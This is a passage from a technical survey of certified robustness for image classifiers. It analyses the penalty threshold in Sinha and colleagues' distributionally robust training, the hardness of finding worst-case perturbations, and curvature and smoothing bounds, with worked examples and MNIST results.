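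A Euclidean certificate covers ∞-norm attacks indirectly. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a squared Euclidean distance of 7.84, so a certificate at $\rho = 7.84$ includes every attack with an ∞-norm budget of 0.1. The bound then contains a term of $7.84\gamma$. A misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.69, so a certified loss above 0.69 is compatible with an error rate of 100%. The certified loss can stay below 0.69 only if $\gamma$ is under 0.088. Even under the weaker condition $\gamma > L/2$ for the squared distance, the proofs can give a useful bound for this attack only if the network's $L$ is below about 0.18.

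## Theory past the threshold: what is hard and what still holds

When the penalty $\gamma$ falls below the threshold $L$, the certificate formula stays valid, but gradient steps no longer reliably compute the value it needs. Sinha and colleagues do not always separate the formula's validity from the difficulty of computing that value. In the extended version, they describe a network whose inner problem is not strongly concave for over 10% of the data, and conclude that they "no longer have guarantees of performance", which is a broader conclusion than their theorems support.

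### The bound and its computation

Theorem 3, the certificate for new data, does not need the threshold. Given duality, its proof only has to show that the average surrogate on the training set is close to its average over the true distribution. If the loss lies between $-M_\ell$ and $M_\ell$, then so does the surrogate:

$$-M_\ell \;\le\; \ell(\theta; z_0) \;\le\; \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) \;\le\; \sup_z \ell(\theta; z) \;\le\; M_\ell.$$

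The surrogate is also no more sensitive to the parameters than the loss is. If a change in $\theta$ changes the loss by at most $a$ on every input, it also changes $\ell - \gamma c$ by at most $a$, and therefore changes the maximum by at most $a$. The standard sampling argument uses only these two facts, neither of which involves $L$. Proposition 1 assumes a continuous loss, which common networks have, including those with ReLU activations.

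The wording of the test-set certificate fits this reading. Sinha and colleagues state the inequality for all $\gamma$ and $\rho$, and mention a large $\gamma$ only when discussing efficient computation. Theorems 2 and 4 need the threshold, but a certificate for a trained model doesn't use either theorem.

A certificate below the threshold fails when the search underestimates the surrogate. Let $\hat\phi_i$ be the value that the search finds for example $i$, and let $s$ be the average shortfall from the true maximum. On the test set, the correct statement is

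$$\text{worst-case loss} \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_i \hat\phi_i + s.$$

Above the threshold, the size of the gradient at the point where the search stops bounds $s$. Below the threshold, the search gives no bound, but a bound from another source, such as verification software, would make the certificate valid again.

### When a large budget forces a small penalty

Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*, bound the penalty that gives the tightest certificate at a given budget. Suppose that the loss changes at a rate of at most $K$ as the input moves, and that the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance. Their bound then becomes

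$$\gamma \le K\sqrt{2/\rho}.$$

A budget of $\rho$ moves the data by an average distance of at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$, so it raises the loss by at most $K\sqrt{2\rho}$. The worst-case loss is a concave function of the budget, so its slope at $\rho$ is at most its average slope up to that point, which is at most $K\sqrt{2\rho}/\rho$. The best penalty equals the slope at $\rho$, so it has the same upper bound.

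The best penalty is therefore below the threshold for every budget above $2K^2/L^2$. In the worked example, the loss $\sin z + 0.3z$ has $K = 1.3$ and $L = 1$, so this limit is 3.38, but the best penalty already drops below the threshold at a budget of 0.416.

Some losses have no such limit. In linear regression with squared error, $L = 2\|\theta\|^2$, and an example whose prediction is off by $r$ moves a distance of

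$$\frac{2\|\theta\|\,|r|}{\gamma - L}.$$

This distance grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches $L$ from above, so every budget corresponds to some penalty above the threshold unless the model already fits every example exactly. Below the threshold, the surrogate is infinite. Large alterations require a penalty below the threshold only when the loss grows slowly far from the data, as it does for the usual classifiers.

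### How hard it is to find the worst alteration

Lemma 2 of the extended version covers ReLU networks and an adversary who may move each pixel within its own interval, as under an ∞-norm budget. Finding the worst alteration is NP-hard for some parameters $\theta$, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Sinha and colleagues credit the result essentially to Katz and others.

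The proof goes through 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A small construction shows how a network can contain such a puzzle. Let each variable be a pixel between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The expression

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big)$$

is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. To force the pixels to take definite values, add the term $a - \max(0, 2a - 1)$ for each pixel, which is 0 only when the pixel is exactly 0 or 1. A ReLU network can add up all these terms and reverse the sign. Its highest possible output is 0 if the puzzle has a solution, and negative otherwise. An adversary who starts from a uniformly grey image with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and always finds the worst alteration can therefore solve every such puzzle.

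Sinha and colleagues also cite the lemma for the penalised problem, though the lemma as stated does not cover it. The construction extends to that case if the pixels stay between 0 and 1. All black-and-white images are equally far from the grey one, so they all have the same penalty. Shades of grey reduce the penalty, but if the network's output is scaled up enough, they reduce the output by more.

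Smooth activations do not remove the hardness either. The function $\mathrm{ELU}(kx)/k$ differs from ReLU by at most $1/k$, so a smooth network with large weights can approximate a hard ReLU network as closely as needed. The curvature of the loss grows with $k$, so any fixed penalty eventually falls below the threshold.

It is also easier to check that an attack works than to check that none exists. Running the network once is enough to confirm that a given alteration raises the loss above some level. There is no known check of comparable length that no alteration does so, and if one existed for all networks, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. This is one reason why certificates take more computation than attacks.

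Unless P = NP, Lemma 2 rules out a fast method that finds the exact worst case for every network. Any fast certificate must therefore be loose or give no answer for some networks. But the lemma establishes only that hard parameters exist, not that the search is hard on the networks people actually train. The weights in its construction encode a logic puzzle, and there is no evident reason why ordinary training would produce such weights. Programs routinely solve large industrial instances of 3-SAT, even though the general problem is also NP-hard.

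A counting argument covers smooth losses directly and applies to any search that, like gradient ascent, uses only the values and gradients of the loss at chosen points. Suppose the loss is zero everywhere except on a round bump of radius $r$, centred at a distance $R$ from the data point. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, the bump can be as high as $Lr^2/4$. With $r = R/4$ and $\gamma = L/50$, its height is $LR^2/64$ and the penalty for reaching its centre is $LR^2/100$, so the adversary gains by going there.

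In $d$ dimensions, such a bump has more than $2^d$ possible non-overlapping positions at distance $R$. An evaluation that misses the bump returns zero loss and zero gradient, so it rules out at most one position. For an MNIST image, with $d = 784$, a search may need about $10^{236}$ evaluations. The number of positions grows exponentially with the dimension for every penalty below $L/4$. Above the threshold, the loss gained at a bump never exceeds the penalty for moving there.

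The 100,000 random restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran could not have ruled out a bump of this kind. A trained network may well have no such bump, but smoothness alone does not imply this.

### Updating the model when alterations tie

Even if the inner search succeeds, updating the parameters can also go wrong below the threshold, because two quite different alterations can tie for worst. In the worked example, this tie occurs at a penalty of about 0.064, where the worst alteration jumps from 1.76 to 7.66. Training can make ties more common, since lowering the highest peak brings it level with the next one.

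Suppose that alterations A and B of the same input tie for the highest loss, and that the gradients with respect to two parameters are $(2, 1)$ at A and $(-1, 1)$ at B. The robust loss is the higher of the two losses. To first order, a step of length factor 0.1 has these effects:

| Gradient the step goes against | Change at A | Change at B | Change in robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gradient, $(2, 1)$ | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
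| B's gradient, $(-1, 1)$ | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| One third of A's plus two thirds of B's, $(0, 1)$ | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A descent step using either alteration's gradient alone raises the robust loss, although a step using a mixture of the two lowers it. This is consistent with Danskin's theorem, which says that when several worst alterations have gradients $g_i$, the robust loss changes in direction $v$ at the rate $\max_i \langle g_i, v\rangle$. A small step therefore helps only if it lowers the loss at all of them.

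The same problem can occur without an exact tie. If the loss at A is only slightly higher than at B, a search that returns B finds almost the right loss value, but the update still raises the loss at A. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a nearly optimal alteration produces a gradient far from any valid gradient for the outer problem. More accurate loss values therefore do not guarantee better updates.

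The problem largely disappears if the loss is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the training objective is then convex at every penalty, including those below the threshold. If the search returns an alteration $\hat z$ within $\tau$ of the maximum, and $g$ is the gradient there, then for any other parameters $\theta'$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta'; z_0) \;\ge\; \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) - \tau + \langle g,\, \theta' - \theta\rangle.$$

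With this inequality, the standard analysis of gradient steps shows that small enough steps bring the robust loss to within about $\tau$ of its minimum. A single step may still raise the loss, but the errors do not accumulate.

Very wide networks come close to this convex case. With enough units in each layer, training can fit the data while barely changing any individual weight, and over such small changes the network's output is nearly linear in the weights. Convergence arguments that use this near-convexity assume that the weights stay near their random starting values and that some network in that neighbourhood is already robust on the training data. Practical networks may not satisfy either assumption. The inner search is also as hard as before, because the loss can have many peaks as a function of the input even when it is convex in the weights. If the search misses the worst alteration,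 the argument shows only that the loss becomes small on the alterations the search finds.

### Smoothing the maximum

Liu and colleagues avoid choosing a single alteration. They replace the maximum with a smoothed version,

$$\tilde\Phi_\mu(\theta; x) = \mu \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\exp\big(\Psi(\theta, z; x)/\mu\big)\big],$$

where $\Psi$ is the adversary's objective, $z$ is a random draw from all permitted inputs, and $\mu$ controls the amount of smoothing. As $\mu$ shrinks, the worst inputs dominate the average and the expression approaches the true maximum. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients at all permitted inputs, with the most weight on the worst. If A and B were the only choices in the example above, the gradient would be $(0.5, 1)$. A step of 0.1 against it lowers the loss by 0.2 at A and by 0.05 at B.

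With this change they prove convergence without assuming concavity in the input. As in Theorem 2, the limit is a stationary point, but because the objective has kinks, "stationary" here means that some mixture of gradients equals zero. The number of samples needed for a tolerance of $e$ grows roughly as $1/e^6$, so halving the tolerance takes about 64 times as many samples.

The proof assumes a sufficiently accurate estimate of the smoothed gradient. When the objective has many separate peaks, getting that estimate still requires a difficult search for the peaks that matter. In the image experiments, the algorithm takes 15 gradient steps from a point near the original image, adds random noise to the result eight times, and keeps the samples that increase the objective. These samples come from around a single point, so they may provide no information about a higher peak elsewhere. The proof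 also requires the gradient to change smoothly with the parameters, but the image classifiers in the experiments use ReLU activations.

The measured benefit is small. On slightly noisy images from Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), the smoothed method reached 93.09% accuracy, compared with 92.64% for a method that uses the single alteration found by the search. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), the figures were 86.64% and 86.41%. The noise was random, so these tests are weak evidence of how the methods would perform against an adversary. In a separate regression experiment with an ∞-norm budget, ordinary projected gradient training had the lowest average error on all three datasets, by narrow margins.

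The smoothed value cannot serve as a certificate by itself, because it never exceeds the true maximum. Liu and colleagues do bound the gap. For inputs with $m$ dimensions in a connected region of diameter $D$, and with $K$ bounding how fast the objective changes, the gap is at most

$$2\mu\left[K + m \log\frac{1 + 2D}{\mu}\right].$$

Adding this to the exact smoothed value would give a valid upper bound at any penalty. For MNIST, with $m = 784$, $D = 28$ and $K = 1$, reducing the gap to 0.1 requires $\mu \approx 4 \times 10^{-6}$. Someone would then have to average over the entire space of images precisely enough to catch every narrow peak, which for a deep network is no easier than finding the maximum.

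### Generalisation without a threshold

Generalisation results depend less on the threshold because they concern the true worst-case loss, whether or not anyone can compute it. Le and Malick proved a bound on the average loss on new data under conditions that do not involve a penalty. They assume that the set of possible inputs is closed and bounded, that the losses are continuous, and that the class of models is compact, which holds for networks with bounded weights. The closest earlier result, by Azizian and others, additionally required differentiable losses and the squared Euclidean distance as the cost.

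Le and Malick also bound how pessimistic the robust loss can be. With high probability, the worst-case loss around the training set at radius $\rho$ is no higher than the worst-case loss around the true distribution at radius $\rho + \alpha/\sqrt n$, where $\alpha$ is the constant from their main theorem. This holds only if $\rho$ is at most $\rho_{\text{crit}}/4 - \alpha/\sqrt n$. The critical radius $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest value, over all models in the class, of the average transport cost from the data to the nearest inputs where the model's loss is highest.

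The three data points from the background section, at distances 0.5, 1.6 and 3 from the boundary, illustrate the critical radius, although their error count is not a continuous loss. Moving all three across the boundary requires a budget equal to their average squared distance, $(0.25 + 2.56 + 9)/3 \approx 3.94$. At that budget the adversary makes every prediction wrong, so a larger budget cannot increase the error. If this were the only model in the class, the bound on pessimism would apply up to a budget of just under 1, minus the sampling term.

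For linear and logistic regression, Le and Malick can estimate the critical radius and another constant that $\alpha$ depends on. For a deep network, their theorem does not help compute the robust loss, and it does not cover cases where a weak search underestimates that loss.

The same obstacle arises with other sets of distributions. Le and Malick mention work by Bennouna and others (2023) on deep learning with sets that combine adversarial alterations and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how strongly one distribution reweights another. Reweighting lets the adversary emphasise examples that are under-represented in the training sample by chance. Once the worst-case loss of each example is known, finding the worst weights is a simple convex problem, but finding those losses still requires the inner maximisation.

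### Upper bounds that need no concavity

It is possible to bound the surrogate from above without finding its peak. If the loss changes at a rate of at most $K$, then moving an input a distance $t$ gains at most $Kt$ and costs $\gamma t^2/2$. The difference is largest at $t = K/\gamma$, so

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) \;\le\; \ell(\theta; z_0) + \frac{K^2}{2\gamma}$$

at every positive penalty. Putting this into the duality formula and choosing the best $\gamma$ shows that the worst-case loss is at most the average loss plus $K\sqrt{2\rho}$. This is the Lipschitz bound, named after the constant $K$. For the worked example, it compares with the best certificate available at or above the threshold as follows:

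| Budget $\rho$ | True worst-case loss | Best certificate with $\gamma \ge 1$ | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.163 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 10.65 | 5.81 |
| 100 | 5.24 | 100.65 | 18.38 |

Sinha and colleagues' certificate is tighter than the cruder Lipschitz bound at small budgets, where the local shape of the loss matters most. At large budgets, the penalty term $\gamma\rho$ dominates and the Lipschitz bound becomes tighter.

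An alternative that takes less computation replaces $K$ with the typical size of the gradient at the data points. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, attributes this approach to work including Bai and others (2023). For the squared Euclidean cost, the estimate is the average loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the root mean square of the gradient norms. It needs one gradient per example, so it is easy to compute for a deep network, but Chu notes that it is accurate only as the budget shrinks to zero and is not an upper bound.

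In the worked example, it can fail if the data point is at $z = 2$ instead of 0. The gradient there has size 0.116, so the estimated rise in loss for a move of length 6 is 0.70. Moving from 2 to 8 actually raises the loss by 1.88, because the gradient at 2 contains no information about the next peak.

Chu's own bound holds at any budget and requires neither smoothness nor a finite $K$. It uses the growth function, the largest rise in the loss from moving any single data point by at most a distance $t$. If this rise is plotted against the squared distance, the lowest concave curve on or above the plot gives the bound. The average loss can increase by no more than the curve's height at the squared-distance budget. With one data point, as in the worked example, the bound equals the true worst case.

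The bound can be loose with several data points because it treats all of them like the most vulnerable one. In the three-point example, point A crosses the boundary at a squared distance of 0.25, so the concave curve reaches 100% there. At the average budget of 1, the bound is therefore 100% error, while the true worst case is 67%. Chu also gives a lower bound, which assigns every point the same share of the budget and lets a fraction of each point's weight travel farther. It is 50% in this example.

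For a deep network, the growth function is itself a maximum over alterations, and Chu acknowledges that computing it exactly is often intractable. The practical substitute, the adversarial score, bounds how far each layer can spread two inputs apart and combines these bounds through the network. For a layer of sigmoid units, which squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1, the score in the ∞-norm is

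$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t/2}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{t/2}}.$$

At $t = 10$ the score is 0.99, whereas the Lipschitz bound of $t/4$ is 2.5. The score is lower because it includes the limit of 1 on how much a sigmoid's output can change.

Linear layers and ReLU activations do not level off in this way, and their scores equal their Lipschitz bounds. The score of the ELU activation that Sinha and colleagues recommend also equals its Lipschitz bound, because ELU has slope 1 for all positive inputs. For a plain ReLU or ELU network, Chu's score is therefore the distance multiplied by the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

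Chu computed the score for a small network that predicted travel times to the centre of Madrid. The network had two hidden layers of 16 tanh units, and tanh is another activation that levels off. The score was consistently tighter than the Lipschitz bound for budgets up to 0.001. On MNIST, Chu measured the gap between training and test accuracy but did not compute certificates for the classifiers.

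The score is easy to compute for a deep network, but it may be too large to be useful. Chu describes the resulting complexity bounds as independent of depth, yet they still contain the product of the layers' constants. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024. According to the bound, an alteration of length 0.01 could then move the network's output by as much as 10.24, even if every alteration of that size actually has a much smaller effect.

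## Calculations: how large the penalty must be for real networks

Training is in the guaranteed regime when the penalty $\gamma$ exceeds $L$, the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change as the input moves. Computing $L$ exactly for a neural network is hard because it requires searching over all inputs, so Sinha and colleagues, in the extended version of their paper, compute an upper bound on $L$ from the network's weights. Any penalty above this bound also exceeds $L$, but a penalty below it may or may not.

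### A bound built from the layers

Each layer $l$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $\theta_l$ and then applies an operation such as an activation. Under Assumption E, every operation has two constants. $L^0_l$ limits how much the operation can stretch the distance between two inputs, and $L^1_l$ limits how fast its derivative changes. Both equal 1 for ELU. For the sigmoid they are 1/4 and 1/10, and for average pooling over separate 2 × 2 blocks they are 1/2 and 0. ReLU has no finite $L^1_l$.

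Let $\|\theta_l\|$ be the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The bound uses two quantities:

$$\alpha_l = \prod_{j=1}^{l} L^0_j\,\|\theta_j\|, \qquad \beta_l = \alpha_l \sum_{j=1}^{l} \frac{L^1_j}{(L^0_j)^2}\,\alpha_j.$$

Proposition 5 states that the output of the first $l$ layers changes at a rate of at most $\alpha_l$, and that its derivative changes at a rate of at most $\beta_l$. The proof uses the chain rule to write the derivative as a product with one factor per layer. When the input moves, the factor for layer $j$ changes in proportion to how much the earlier layers stretch the movement. Those layers also appear as factors in the derivative, so their norms enter twice. The norms of the later layers enter once, and summing the contributions of all layers gives $\beta_l$.

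Corollary 4 adds the last step, in which the network turns its scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm. For a network with $K$ layers,

$$L \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\beta_K + \alpha_K^2.$$

A network with one input $x$, one hidden ELU unit $h$ of weight 2, and two output scores, $h$ and $-h$, is small enough to check by hand. The output weights $(1, -1)$ have norm $\sqrt2$. This gives $\alpha_1 = 2$ and $\alpha_2 = 2\sqrt2$. The output layer is linear and adds no curvature, so $\beta_2 = \alpha_2\alpha_1 = 4\sqrt2$. The bound is

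$$\sqrt2 \cdot 4\sqrt2 + (2\sqrt2)^2 = 16.$$

The true value of $L$ is 8, which the loss for the second label approaches as $x$ rises to 0. Part of the gap comes from combining worst cases that occur at different inputs. The loss is steepest where the network is confidently wrong, but ELU curves most near $x = 0$, where the two labels are about equally likely.

As more hidden layers of weight 2 are added, the bound rises from 16 to 80 and then 352, growing roughly fourfold with each layer and reaching about 6.3 million with ten hidden layers. The true $L$ in this network is at least half the bound at every depth, because there is only one direction for the layers to stretch. In a wide network, successive layers usually stretch different directions most. Multiplying their norms ignores this and can overstate $L$. Sinha and colleagues warn that their bounds can be "prohibitively loose for deep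 architectures".

### The bound on MNIST

In Appendix A.6 of the extended version, Sinha and colleagues trained digit classifiers with several penalties, computed the bound for each, and ran projected gradient attacks under the ∞-norm. The table gives the share of test images each model got wrong.

| Training | Bound on $L$ | No attack | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
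| $\gamma = 1$ | 1,230,000 | 1.5% | 11.2% | 48.4% | 91.6% | 99.4% |
| $\gamma = 10^2$ | 1,810,000 | 1.5% | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $\gamma = 10^4$ | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $\gamma = 10^6$ | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $\gamma = 10^7$ | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last penalty exceeds the bound. With the squared Euclidean cost, half the bound would be enough, so $\gamma = 10^6$ is also just large enough. At both penalties, the model is as vulnerable as one from ordinary training.

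The reason is that training barely alters the images. At the maximum of the inner problem, the gradient of the loss balances the gradient of the penalty, so an image moves a distance equal to the length of the loss gradient divided by $2\gamma$. If the gradient has length 10 and $\gamma = 10^7$, the image moves by 0.0000005, far less than one brightness step of 0.004.

With $\gamma = 1$, about a millionth of the bound, the error under the weakest attack falls to 11.2% with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. This improvement has been measured but not proved, and it is largely unrelated to the bound, which fell by only 38%.

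The bound is also too large for a useful certificate. The certified loss limits the error rate only if it is below 0.69. Even when $\gamma$ is about 985,000, half the bound, this requires a budget $\rho$ below $7 \times 10^{-7}$. An attack that changes every pixel by 0.05 has a squared length of 1.96, which is 2.8 million times that budget.

The true threshold may be much lower than 1.97 million. For another MNIST network, trained with a penalty of about 0.37, Sinha and colleagues report that the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. As the worked example showed, though, checking at the data points does not prove strong concavity.

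### Lowering the bound by shrinking the weights

Since the bound depends on the size of the weights, Sinha and colleagues next added weight regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. They regularised the earlier layers more heavily because every term of the bound contains the square of the first layer's norm, so halving that norm cuts the bound to a quarter. They kept the regularisation strength of the later layers at 0.01 throughout.

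| Strength on earlier layers | Training | Bound on $L$ | No attack | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Ordinary | 7,770 | 4.5% | 31.8% | 85.5% |
| 0.05 | $\gamma = 10^4$ | 7,750 | 4.8% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| 0.05 | $\gamma = 1$ | 8,690 | 4.1% | 18.3% | 60.6% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 5,060 | 5.9% | 35.3% | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | $\gamma = 10^4$ | 4,760 | 6.0% | 34.9% | 85.1% |
| 0.1 | $\gamma = 1$ | 5,800 | 5.6% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
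| 0.5 | Ordinary | 576 | 11.7% | 43.3% | 85.2% |
| 0.5 | $\gamma = 10^3$ | 804 | 11.5% | 43.6% | 84.6% |
| 0.5 | $\gamma = 1$ | 587 | 11.7% | 36.4% | 71.7% |

Even the lightest regularisation reduced the bound about 250-fold, and the heaviest reduced it to hundreds. Training is in the guaranteed regime at a penalty of $10^4$, or $10^3$ for the heaviest regularisation, but it barely improves on ordinary training with the same regularisation. Apart from one improvement of 3 points, the differences under attack are about a point or less and go in both directions. A penalty of 10 lowers the error at 0.05 by 0.4 to 2.8 points, but it is well below all three bounds.

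Sinha and colleagues write that the most heavily regularised models have appreciable robustness at large penalties. The comparison with ordinary training suggests that the regularisation is responsible. The lightest regularisation alone cut the error at 0.05 from 96.5% to 31.8%, while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by 3 points.

Sinha and colleagues could not easily find a setting for this architecture that kept the penalty above the bound, kept the error on unaltered images below 10%, and gave clearly more robustness than ordinary training. Such a setting may still exist. Weight regularisation reduces curvature only indirectly, because it shrinks all large weights whether or not they contribute much to the bound. The bound itself may also be far above the true $L$.

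### Guaranteed training on image features

Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment with a guarantee on Stanford Dogs, photographs of 120 breeds, using 2,000 training images. They started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier already trained on the large ImageNet dataset. Their bound is vacuous for the whole network, even with smooth activations in place of ReLU. If 50 layers each had a stretch factor of 2, $\alpha_K^2$ alone would be about $10^{30}$.

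They therefore froze most of the network and let the adversary alter the frozen part's output, a block of 7 × 7 × 2,048 features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They trained a small classifier on these features, with one convolutional layer, an ELU activation and a final linear layer. The bound for this classifier was only 822.5, and they set $\gamma = 10^5$. The inner objective levelled off within 20 gradient steps, as the theory predicts.

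This is a real example of training in the guaranteed regime, but the guarantee covers only tiny changes. Even with $\gamma$ at half the bound, a certified loss below 0.69 requires a squared distance of less than 0.0017. Spread evenly over the 100,352 features, that is a change of about 0.00013 to each. The chosen penalty was more than 100 times the bound, which makes the permitted changes even smaller.

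The guarantee also does not extend to changes in the photograph, because the frozen layers may amplify a small change to the pixels. Bounding the amplification would bring back the product of norms that made the bound for the whole network vacuous. When Sinha and colleagues trained the whole network against pixel changes, they used a penalty that the bound did not justify.

### Training with a penalty on curvature

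Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived a similar bound and added it directly to the training objective. They worked with the score difference $f$, the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. The classifier prefers the correct label as long as $f$ is positive, so an attacker who may move the input $x_0$ by at most a distance $r$ tries to minimise $f$. The penalised version of this problem is

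$$\min_x \; f(x) + \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\|x - x_0\|^2 - r^2\right),$$

where $\eta$ plays the role of $\gamma$. If the curvature of $f$ is never below $m$, a negative number, the problem is convex for every $\eta \ge -m$. This is the same argument as inequality (4) of Sinha and colleagues with the signs reversed.

Singla and Feizi then look for the value of $\eta$ that gives the best bound. If the resulting alteration has length exactly $r$, the budget chosen in advance, it is provably the worst alteration within that distance. Penalised adversarial training does not guarantee finding the worst alteration for a preset budget.

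Singla and Feizi bound the curvature of a two-layer network without multiplying norms. The matrix of second derivatives of $f$ is $W_1^\top D\,W_1$, where $W_1$ holds the first-layer weights and $D$ is diagonal. Each diagonal entry of $D$ is a difference of output weights times the second derivative of the activation. Only that second derivative depends on the input, so setting all the entries to their highest or all to their lowest possible values gives two fixed matrices, and the true matrix always lies between them. Their extreme eigenvalues bound the curvature at every input. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi use products of norms.

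The bound was tested on MNIST with fully connected sigmoid networks of 1,024 units per layer, trained on alterations found by the paper's own attack. The table compares networks without the curvature penalty to networks with it set to 0.01. The lower estimate comes from the largest curvature measured at the test images.

| Layers | Lower estimate, no penalty | Upper bound, no penalty | Upper bound with penalty | Accuracy without and with penalty |
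|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 5.5 | 98.8%, 98.6% |
| 3 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 8.7 | 98.5%, 98.2% |
| 4 | 87.0 | 343,582 | 10.2 | 98.2%, 97.8% |

The measured curvature grew 12-fold from two layers to four, while the bound grew nearly 4,800-fold. Penalizing curvature removed most of this growth and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy by roughly 0.5 to 3 points, and the attack then found the provably worst alteration of length 0.5 for every input. Without a penalty, it did so for 5% of inputs on the two-layer network and for none on the deeper ones.

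These networks come much closer to the three aims that Sinha and colleagues could not meet together. Singla and Feizi report that a two-layer network with 98.7% ordinary accuracy has a certified accuracy of 69.8% at a distance of 1.58. That distance includes every change of up to 0.05 per pixel, since such changes move an image by at most $0.05 \times \sqrt{784} = 1.4$. Under attacks of this size, the guaranteed but unregularised model of Sinha and colleagues classified only 3.4% of images correctly.

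However, Singla and Feizi's standard certificate considers only the runner-up label, so it does not formally rule out a change to a third label, though their certificates for other labels were larger on average. Certified accuracy at the same distance also fell to 57.8% with three layers and 53.2% with four. The numbers in their curvature table concern the score difference, so they are not thresholds for $\gamma$. Converting them to the loss adds a term for the squared slope, like $\alpha_K^2$ in Corollary 4.

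A loose curvature bound can also fail to certify robustness that another method can prove. For four-layer sigmoid networks from projected gradient training, Singla and Feizi measured 96.3% accuracy under attack at distance 0.5 but a certified accuracy of 0%. The curvature bound certified an average distance of 0.0066. CROWN, which encloses the network's output between simpler functions, certified an average distance of 0.25 on the same kind of network.

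### Bounds that hold near one input

A bound on $L$ that covers every possible input includes regions the adversary would never reach. Singla and Feizi tried a local bound. They computed a certified distance from the global bound, recalculated the curvature within that distance, and repeated this five times. For an ordinary two-layer network, the average certified distance rose from 0.50 to 0.58. With the curvature penalty, it rose only from 1.57 to 1.60. A simple extension to deeper networks gave no significant improvement.

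Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, extended curvature bounds to networks with several outputs and to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. If $h$ applies $g$ first and then $f$, their rule for the Euclidean norm is

$$L_{Dh} \;\le\; L_{Dg}\,L_f + L_{Df}\,L_g^2,$$

where $L_f$ bounds how fast $f$ changes and $L_{Df}$ bounds how fast its derivative changes. Proposition 5 follows the same logic, but here any valid estimate of $L_f$ and $L_g$ may replace the product of norms. A tighter estimate of how much a group of layers stretches its input therefore gives a tighter curvature bound.

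They also define an anchored constant, which compares the derivative at one chosen input with the derivative at every other input, instead of comparing all pairs. It is never larger than the global constant. For tanh itself, rather than its derivative, the anchored constant at 2 is below 0.582, while the global constant is 1.

An anchored constant $L(z_0)$ is not enough to prove that the inner problem has a single peak. It is enough for a certificate, because the parabola drawn at the data point still lies above the loss. When the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance and $\gamma > L(z_0)$, the robust surrogate satisfies

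$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) \;\le\; \ell(\theta; z_0) + \frac{\|\nabla_z \ell(\theta; z_0)\|^2}{2\,(\gamma - L(z_0))}.$$

In the worked example, with the loss $\sin z + 0.3z$ and the data at 0, the global constant is 1 and the anchored constant is about 0.725. At $\gamma = 2$, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.66 with the anchored constant and 0.85 with the global one. Gradient ascent gives the exact value of 0.386, so both bounds are valid but loose.

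Entesari and colleagues use the same parabola to derive a closed formula for a certified distance. If the correct label leads by 2 points and the gradient of the score difference has length 1, a curvature bound of 1 certifies a distance of 1.24, a bound of 100 certifies 0.19, and a bound of 10,000 certifies 0.02. When the curvature bound is large, reducing it 100-fold increases the certified distance only about tenfold.

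*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) also computes local bounds on how fast the network's output changes. It works out which values can reach each layer from a given region of inputs and uses them to narrow the range of possible slopes before moving to the next layer. These bounds do not limit $L$, which concerns the gradient. They could give tighter values of $L_f$ and $L_g$ for the rule above, but the curvature of each layer still needs its own bound.

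Local bounds on curvature could lower the threshold if the adversary provably stays within the region they cover. If the loss changes at a rate of at most $K$ and the penalty is $\gamma/2$ times the squared distance, every peak of the inner problem lies within $K/\gamma$ of the data point, because the gradients of the loss and the penalty must be equal there. It is then enough for $\gamma$ to exceed the curvature inside that ball. But lowering $\gamma$ enlarges the ball, which raises the local bound toward the global one.

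### Smoothing the loss with noise

Adding random noise to the input lowers the threshold without any calculation over layers. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, replace the loss by its average over Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel:

$$\hat\ell(\theta; x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(\theta; x + z)\big].$$

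If the original loss lies between 0 and $M$, the gradient of $\hat\ell$ changes at a rate of at most $2M/\sigma^2$ (their Lemma 1). This holds at any depth and for any weights, including in ReLU networks, because a sharp peak in the loss contributes little to an average over a wide region.

The published proof drops a factor equal to the number of pixels in one step, but the lemma is correct. Along any single direction, the curvature of $\hat\ell$ is

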